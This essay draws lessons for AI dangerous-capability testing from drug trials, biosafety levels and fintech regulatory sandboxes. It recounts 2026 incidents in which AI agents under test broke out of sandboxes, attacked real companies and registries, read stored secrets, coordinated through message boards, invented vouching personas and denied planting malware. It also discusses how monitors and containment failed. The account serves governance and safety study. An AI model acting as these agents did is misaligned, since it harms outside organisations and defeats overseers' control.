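# What dangerous-capability testing can learn from fintech sandboxes, biosafety levels and clinical trials

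## What a controlled exemption is, and how capability tests resemble one

A dangerous-capability test, or capability test, checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or working with a dangerous virus. The companies that build the most advanced models (developers) run these tests, and so do outside bodies (evaluators), including contractors and government institutes. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards (the filters, monitoring and other protections around the released version), so a model under test can do things that its developer doesn't let ordinary customers do with it. In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed several tests in which models had acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

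Other fields have longer experience of permitting dangerous activities. Drug companies give unapproved medicines to volunteers, laboratories keep lethal pathogens, and financial start-ups try out products on real customers before they hold a full licence. Each relies on a controlled exemption, which is permission to do something normally prohibited or restricted, subject to conditions and limits on scope and duration. Such an exemption has five parts: who grants it, what it permits, what contains the hazard, what the holder must report, and what ends it. These are worth examining separately because a regime can be strict about one and lax about another.

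### Three regimes

US law requires a company to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing a new drug, and approval depends on data from people who have taken it. Companies can collect that data under an investigational new drug application, or IND. While an IND is in effect, the drug is exempt from the approval requirement and the company may ship it for the trial. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), also calls the IND a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". An IND takes effect automatically thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. The first trials are small, generally 20 to 80 people under close monitoring. If the drug is suspected of causing an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the company must report it within seven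 days. The FDA can suspend the trial or terminate the IND.

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels, which set out how much containment the work needs. They need separate permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess a select agent without a certificate, unless a specific exception applies. The certificate covers one physical location, named agents and specific activities, and it lasts three years at most. Even with a certificate, a laboratory needs separate approval from the health secretary for the experiments listed in eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, and the secretary can revoke that approval. If an agent gets past the laboratory's primary barriers or exposes a worker, the laboratory must immediately notify one of two federal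 agencies, according to the federal regulation reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

The third regime comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a scheme in which firms test new products on real consumers, typically on a small scale and for a limited time, as the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guidance explains. The scheme meets the definition of a controlled exemption used here because it lets a firm do something it otherwise could not, within limits and for a while. The FCA itself calls the scheme "not regulatory exempt", because a firm must get an authorisation or registration before it carries out a regulated activity. But that authorisation is restricted to the agreed test. The FCA may also waive or modify its own rules for the test, or promise in a letter to take no disciplinary action while the test lasts. It cannot waive national or international law, and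 its letter does not affect the firm's liability to consumers.

### Why testers want the most a model can do

Simply asking a model questions does not show its full ability, so testers have to draw it out, which they call elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. They also build software around the model, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and lets it work through a problem in many steps, and they try to get round its safeguards.

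*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from software security of how much scaffolding can change a test result. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common type of programming error. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times, so the first figure had badly understated what the model could do.

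Performance also depends on how much is spent on computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in an attempt. Each doubling of computing power brought roughly the same gain, and the researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped.

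Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do, since a success proves the ability, but never an upper bound, since a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or tried the wrong thing. This seems right, but it is awkward for containment, because if no failure is conclusive, testers always have some reason to loosen one more condition and try again.

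### Why the safeguards come off

Anthropic ships its Claude models with classifiers, which are programs that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited work such as writing malware. If a tester leaves the classifiers on and the model fails to break into the target, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill or the classifiers stopped it partway. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this as the reason the company runs such tests without the safeguards, since it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. The paper adds that this is safe only if the containment is adequate.

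"Safeguards off" can mean that a model runs without classifiers but keeps any safety training its developer gave it, so it may still refuse a request or stop on its own. The models in the incidents Anthropic reported were in this condition. The term can also mean that the safety training is missing too, as in the "helpful-only" versions Anthropic uses in some tests.

Developers have reason to test a model without its safeguards even if customers will only ever get the protected version. A developer has to know what the model can do before it can decide how strong the safeguards must be. Attackers may also find a way round the safeguards or steal the model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testers can hope to rule out misuse only if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the means to train it further, while the public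 gets monitored access. That advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model itself from leaking, so a test without safeguards must be well guarded.

### What the tests look like

Much of the testing concerns hacking, and a common format is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a target computer and tells the model to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it chooses. A computer can score the task, since the model either produces the flag or does not, and the tester can repeat it many times. Anthropic used 40 such challenges when it began this kind of testing in February 2025.

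A cyber range is a larger test environment that simulates a real network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that ranges are needed because even expert-level flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. One AISI range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The same model solved 73% of the expert-level flag tasks. Even the range was easier than a real company's network would be, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Such tests are hard to run outside a few institutions, which *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues,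 2026) attributes to a shortage of open ranges with more than one machine.

The two formats overlap, since a range can end with a flag. OpenAI (2026) describes a July 2026 AISI exercise in which agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps without a person directing each one, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

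A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model to how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. AISI notes that the tasks must be harmless in themselves and still reveal something about misuse. Such tasks are hard to design. Researchers cannot responsibly let a novice try to cause mass casualties with a model's help, so they substitute a proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart state that a model that fails at the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous thing. If there is some other route to the harm, researchers learn little from a failure at the proxy.

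Hacking tests need less of this substitution. The target is fictional, but the attack techniques would work on a real system with the same flaw. This makes the tests informative, and it is also why containment matters most directly for them.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without touching anything outside. A test sandbox is one that holds a model during a capability test. A regulatory sandbox, like the FCA's, is a legal arrangement under which a firm offers a product to real customers while a regulator watches. Test and regulatory sandboxes have almost nothing in common apart from the name, and they are close to opposites on containment, because a regulatory sandbox exists to bring a product into contact with the outside world, on a small scale. The FCA also runs a "Digital Sandbox", an online platform with data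 sets for building prototypes, which is closer to the computing sense.

A test sandbox need not seal off everything, either. In the July exercise, AISI isolated its agents from the rest of its own systems but deliberately gave them internet access, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). When someone says that a test ran "in a sandbox", it therefore helps to ask which systems the agents could still reach.

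### The five parts in a capability test

A developer that switches off its own safeguards for a test is already granting an exemption, even if nobody calls it one. The FDA and the health secretary lift state prohibitions, whereas a developer mostly lifts restrictions that it placed on its own product. In internal tests, it also grants the exemption to itself.

Outside evaluators receive permission through an agreement. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' filters. Its US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than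 40 evaluations. So the practice is routine, and a government body often receives the permission that it would give in the other three regimes.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the practices that Anthropic has asked of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These practices show the remaining parts most clearly. The permission covers the targets and actions that the tester declares in scope, and the instructions to the model must state them. By default, a hardened sandbox without internet access contains the hazard, and a monitor follows each run in real time. If the model goes out of scope, the run ends and the monitor must alert a human.

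The practices include all five parts, but some are underspecified. As written, the duty to report is met when a person hears of the violation, and no outside authority has to be told. A violation ends only the single run, and the practices do not say how many violations should end the whole series or who would decide that. They also set no expiry date, whereas a select-agent certificate has one. OpenAI was still working out roughly four of the five parts after the tests had gone wrong. In August 2026, it said it would review how it agrees scope with evaluators, how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards, and what it expects on stop conditions and incident notification.

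This exemption also has limits. A developer can turn off its own filter, but it cannot authorize anyone to break into a stranger's computer. The FCA likewise cannot waive national law, but unlike the developer, it tells firms this in advance.

### Measuring the hazard itself

A capability test is meant to measure a hazard. If the model takes over the simulated network, the test has succeeded, even though the result is unwelcome. In a drug trial, by contrast, the company hopes that the medicine works, and harm to a volunteer is an unwanted side effect of finding out. Customers' losses in a fintech pilot are likewise a side effect.

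The contrast is not perfect, because early drug trials also study harm. The eCFR lists the side effects of increasing doses among the things a first-phase trial should determine. But the company running the trial would be glad to find no side effects, while testers who elicit a model's abilities are trying to bring out as much dangerous capability as they can.

This changes what can count as a reason to stop. A drug trial can halt when too many participants are injured, but a successful attack inside a cyber range isn't a reason to stop, because it is the result the testers wanted. They need to watch for out-of-scope actions, which go beyond the limits they intended, and they can recognise these reliably only if they set the limits beforehand.

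Pathogen research is closer in purpose to capability testing. The experiments the eCFR restricts include deliberately transferring drug resistance to a select agent that is not known to acquire it naturally, where this could compromise control of the disease. A scientist who does this makes the hazard worse on purpose, as a tester does with a model. But a model, unlike a virus, can search for ways to complete a task. Anthropic warns that hacking tests favour models that are persistent and creative in working around obstacles, and that testers run these tests many thousands of times.

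## What incident reports show about capability tests in 2026

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed that models under test had acted against outsiders. Most of what is known about these events comes from the organisations involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI gave enough dates to reconstruct who noticed what and when, but Meta released only a short statement.

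### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, on its own research systems. Its usual classifiers were off, and a sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and data sets. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but most of the damage came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

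According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May on an internal service that existed only to supply software packages. By 26 May, some of the agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant.

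On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the right test and saw the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic caused an outage of the service late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline and closed the gaps they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

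By 8 July agents were back on the internet, through previously unknown flaws in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of the server instances behind its data sets and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had let the three outside researchers study its transcripts. Hugging Face published a notice of the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

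OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from one of OpenAI's own stores. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside site, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

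The 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. So OpenAI discovered the break-in because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigators had found an OpenAI hostname in their evidence, so they would probably have connected the break-in to OpenAI before long.

The decision of 27 June seems more instructive than any of the technical failures. The monitoring worked, and people looked at the right evidence but judged it tolerable. Their judgment is easier to understand in a hacking test, where alerts about attacks are expected. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since begun to define which signals require escalation and who may stop a test, which suggests that the on-call staff had no clear stopping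 rule (a criterion fixed in advance for halting a test).

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Some of its hacking tests ran in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. The prompts described the environment to the model as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

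Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all cyber tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have got online. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. On 27 July it contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations, but at first it could reach only two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on a suspicion, which OpenAI's staff had not done in June with firmer evidence, but Anthropic already knew about OpenAI's case.

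In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

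Anthropic soon had to correct the count. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, it found a set from runs with internet access that its search had missed. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, a Claude model reviewed those, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. The September assessment also says that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account left out.

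The contractor, Irregular, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional company name belongs to anyone, but that in this case it overlooked a little-known real domain. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The two accounts may differ because Irregular was writing mainly about the incident that several of its customers shared. Neither company makes clear who was responsible for closing the connection.

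### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI notes that most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figure overstates the number of separate events.

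That agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when a stranger warned publicly that it was malware, the agent denied it. A project maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such cases, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper. It shows that a suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment and that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

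On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. By the time AISI published its account on 4 August, it had told GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the incident took place, and contacted others affected.

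The response was quick, but the problem had been running for up to three days. The agents' first out-of-scope action also came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An expiry date on the permission, like the one on a select-agent certificate, would have forced AISI to reconsider it.

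### Meta, Google and Moonshot

Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) and other outlets. Its spokesperson, quoted by Willison, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave one of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. In a comment to Reuters carried by The News, Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta's statement did not say when the incident was detected, when it was halted or when anyone was notified. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta on 7 August to ask for all three dates, and ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta had released no full incident report.

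OpenAI's models had also attacked real targets during tests in Irregular's environment. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted the contractor. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Four developers therefore had incidents in one contractor's environments. As evidence about containment, these cases are closer to one failure than to four. They are somewhat stronger evidence about the models, since systems from four companies all attacked real targets when they had the chance. But Irregular adds that the real site it discusses lacked common security practices and would have been easy for most leading models to exploit.

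Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is a weaker case. The testing firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox built with AISI's software. Engadget called this an escape in its headline, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, but added that the model hacked no third party. ComplexDiscovery rejects the word "escape", and OODA Loop attributes the event to a misconfigured sandbox. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Moonshot could not set conditions on the test.

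### How long each response took

The dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published allow a rough comparison.

| Case | Cause | Time to detection | Time to halt | Time to notify those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of a closed sandbox | 8 days after the first break-in at Hugging Face (11 to 19 July) | About 5½ hours after the 19 July alert; 22 days after the 27 June alert | 9 days after the first break-in; 1 day after the 19 July alert |
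| Anthropic and Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | About 3 months for the April events; about 7 months for the January incident | Same day as the first suspicious transcripts, but after the affected runs had ended | 3 days after identification for two organisations; no dates published for the others |
| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | Up to 3 days (25 to 28 July) | Within 1 hour of the alert | Within 7 days of the alert (by 4 August) |

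AISI's halt time of an hour looks much better than the rest, but halt time is counted only from when somebody notices the problem. AISI took up to three days to halt after the first out-of-scope action, and Anthropic halted none of its affected runs while they were under way. Faster halting would have helped OpenAI on 19 July, but it would have made little difference to AISI and Anthropic, where nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed.

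### Causes that recur

All of these tests ran without the developers' usual safeguards. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and OpenAI found that an automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tried. But leaving the classifiers on would defeat the purpose of the test.

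A more useful OpenAI result came from preliminary experiments in which it gave its models the surrounding software and standing instructions customers get, including encouragement to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym could then fall more than a hundredfold. Testers probably lose little by adding such an instruction, because a model can stay within bounds and still show what it can do to the intended target. None of Anthropic's four prompts had stated which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet either, according to Out-Law's report on the institute's technical paper.

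Containment was weak in a different way in each case. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment, so one error was enough to put a model online. OpenAI had several controls, but the package service provided a way around them. AISI had a barrier around the institute's other systems, which no agent tried to break through. It had no comparable barrier to the outside world, and the outcome there depended on the caution of strangers who looked at the code.

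Agents at all three organisations were given tasks they could not solve as intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic's research model had been working on its assigned target until the test environment shut that target down after 24 hours. Some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules.

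Anthropic tested this explanation by re-running its research model from the point where the target vanished, with an added command that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. This is fairly good evidence that being unable to finish or quit a task pushes a model to act outside the test environment, though it comes from one model and one transcript. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task.

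Live monitoring was also mostly missing. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its affected runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow monitor would have had time to intervene. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test itself. OpenAI had alerts on its research systems but focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An earlier page might not have been enough, though, because a person saw the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

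Irregular says hacking tests are hard to monitor because their logs are full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate, and most existing tools flag the legitimate ones too. It estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure comes from the model's own dispositions. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline and asked to capture a flag, so they took real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company. Better containment would fix the problem if the fault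 lay only in the set-up, but a fault in the model would reappear whenever containment failed.

By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment issues to the operational one. It called them motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements about them.

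Experiments prompted the change of mind. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the actual run, the model's written reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers then restarted the run at two points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned this possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of attempts.

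The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised that the company was real, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Opus 4.7 presents a milder problem, because it recognised that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

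These experiments are limited because Anthropic relied on other models to grade most of the results, and because a model restarted in the middle of an attack may continue partly because the attack is already under way. But Anthropic revised its account against its own interest, which is a reason to trust the revision more than the original. AISI's findings point in a similar direction, though less clearly, and AISI itself calls the picture mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the scenario.

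OpenAI accepted from the start of its technical report that its models had misbehaved, but attributed this to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also found that the research model probed out-of-bounds infrastructure increasingly often over part of its training, when this sometimes earned a reward. That finding is hard to reconcile with calling the combination rare, as is the fact that two other organisations reported persistent agents and unsolvable tasks within two weeks. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. That is very likely true, but the models could also have been at fault.

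### What the organisations did not notice or report

An organisation writing about its own incident can usually get dates and actions right because it has logs, but an agent's motives are harder to establish. OpenAI writes that its agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

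The organisation also decides what to publish. According to Willison, Google knew about Gemini's three break-ins in July but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Its reason was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anthropic's research model had also stopped when it recognised a real company, but Anthropic published the case within a week of finding it. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so.

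The largest gap is that nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. Chance played a large part in the discovery of the known ones. OpenAI's agents happened to attack OpenAI, Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and AISI's alarm went off because one agent sent data out conspicuously. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The wider search relied on a Claude model to judge the flagged transcripts, so it may also have missed some incidents. AISI is still auditing its past tests. A developer that has never looked has no incidents to disclose, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that looked and found none.

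Outsiders have kept finding more incidents. In September, three independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. The researchers had already helped to show that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Willison thinks the wiki activity came from training rather than from capability tests, so it doesn't belong in a count of test incidents, but it shows how long such activity can go unreported. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that it had checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic. The edits appear to have started on 12 May.

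## What laboratory accident records show about biosafety levels

Biologists began publishing reports of laboratory infections around 1900, so their accident record is far longer than that of AI testers. In both fields, nobody knows how many accidents went unnoticed or unreported. In 2023, Anthropic modeled its own AI safety levels on biosafety levels.

### How the four levels work

US laboratories take their biosafety levels from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health first issued in 1984. The current version, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation. Each level combines working practices, protective barriers and building design, and adds to the level below it.

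| Level | Typical organisms | Working practices | Barriers | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-studied organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Standard good practice, such as hand-washing | Coats and gloves as needed | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| 2 | Organisms that cause human disease, mainly through cuts, swallowing or splashes | Limited access, warning signs, care with needles | Ventilated safety cabinet for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets | Steriliser for waste |
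| 3 | Organisms that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease | Controlled access, decontamination of all waste | Safety cabinet for all open work, respirators as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors; air flows inward and does not recirculate |
| 4 | Exotic organisms that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with its own air and decontamination systems |

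A biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. The assessment considers both the organism and what the staff will do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. Growing litres of a bacterium can therefore call for more containment than examining a patient's sample that contains it. Biologists rank organisms by danger in risk groups numbered 1 to 4, but according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* these only correlate with biosafety levels. Weakened strains can need less containment. The 2009 edition of the CDC's manual lists vaccine strains of level 3 and level 4 viruses that laboratories may handle at level 2.

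For capability tests, this suggests that containment should depend on the test as well as the model. A model needs little containment when it answers multiple-choice questions about viruses, but a great deal when it spends hours attacking a cyber range with hacking tools. Laboratory staff write their protocol in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps, so a tester can set the tools, time and network connections in advance but not the procedure. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* addresses a related problem in "self-driving" laboratories, which automate experiments, by proposing containment standards that include conditions for halting an experiment until someone has reviewed it.

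### Asilomar and weakened organisms

In 1974 the CDC published a classification of organisms by hazard, and its four classes became the basis for the biosafety levels. Scientists were learning to splice DNA from different species, and they could not tell from any classification how dangerous the results would be. In February 1975 the biologists Paul Berg and Maxine Singer and their colleagues brought about 140 people to Asilomar, in California, to draw up voluntary guidelines. Most were biologists, but lawyers and physicians also took part.

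The participants set stricter containment for experiments they judged riskier. They also combined physical containment with biological containment, which uses organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For instance, a bacterium that depends on a nutrient only the laboratory supplies will die if it escapes. Physical and biological containment fail for different reasons, so a single mistake is unlikely to defeat both.

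Testers cannot copy this directly, because weakening a model's dangerous abilities would ruin the measurement, but they can weaken things the test does not measure. OpenAI's instruction to stay within bounds is one example, though it works only if the model follows it. Computing power is a closer match to the missing nutrient, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers stops when the developer cuts it off, wherever on the internet it has been acting. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 do not depend on their developer in this way, since anyone can run a copy.

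OpenAI could have cut off its agents at any time in the summer of 2026, but this didn't help until somebody decided to do it, whereas the bacterium dies without anyone having to decide. A test could come closer to the bacterium's automatic safeguard if the agent's access to computing power expired every few hours unless a person checked its activity and renewed the access.

### What the infection counts show

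In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike published the best-known early count of laboratory infections, an analysis of 3,921 cases. By 1978 the total from studies by Pike and his colleague Sulkin had reached 4,079 infections and 168 deaths, according to CDC's 2009 manual. For more than 80% of the infections reported before 1978, investigators could not identify an accident. Often they knew only that the person had worked with the organism or near somebody who had.

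So containment usually failed without anyone noticing at the time. Most of these infections came to light because people fell ill, and a scheme that recorded only spills and needle injuries would have missed them. Similarly, Anthropic's incidents came to light only in old transcripts. In both fields, someone has to look for the effects of accidents as well as the accidents themselves.

Harding and Byers, two biosafety specialists, searched the literature for the following 20 years. They found 1,267 infections with symptoms, 663 without, and 22 deaths. Clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples, accounted for 45% of the total, up from 17% in the earlier surveys. CDC suggests the share rose because these laboratories had become better at checking their employees' health, or because their containment was inadequate while staff were still identifying a culture. In a later review, *Laboratory-Associated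 Infections*, Byers and Harding argue that systematic reporting would help show which containment practices work.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. The figures come from a search of journals, biosafety databases and online reports. The United States accounted for 238 of the infections, including 109 from a single outbreak of *Salmonella* in teaching and clinical laboratories. The high US share probably reflects where people publish such cases more than where they happen.

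The reviewers attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors. Their definition is broad and includes suspected breaches and inadequate training, but the figure still suggests that better cabinets and buildings would not have prevented most of these cases. The number of escapes is a poor guide to the harm they do, because their effects differed enormously. Several infected nobody, while one from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis.

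*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reports 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. This is more than twice the total in Blacksell and colleagues' review. Three more years of data can hardly explain that, so much of the difference must come from how the reviewers searched and what they included. The 2025 review also describes most causes as unknown or under-reported, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% that Blacksell and colleagues attribute to procedural errors.

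None of these reviews can give an infection rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens or for how long. Only three of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found involved pathogens in risk group 4. That low number could reflect how well level 4 containment works or how few people work in it, and the data cannot show which. The apparent fall in infections since Pike's time is equally hard to explain. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) adds that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and that the published reports significantly understate the problem.

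*Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the levels themselves. It examines which of 1,126 incidents led to deaths or to outbreaks of at least five cases. In regression models that account for several risk factors at once, incidents at higher-containment facilities were less likely to have these outcomes. This is evidence that containment limits the damage from an incident, but it doesn't show how often incidents happen. The difference may also be partly due to reporting. If high-containment laboratories report minor exposures that an ordinary laboratory would ignore, their average incident will look milder.

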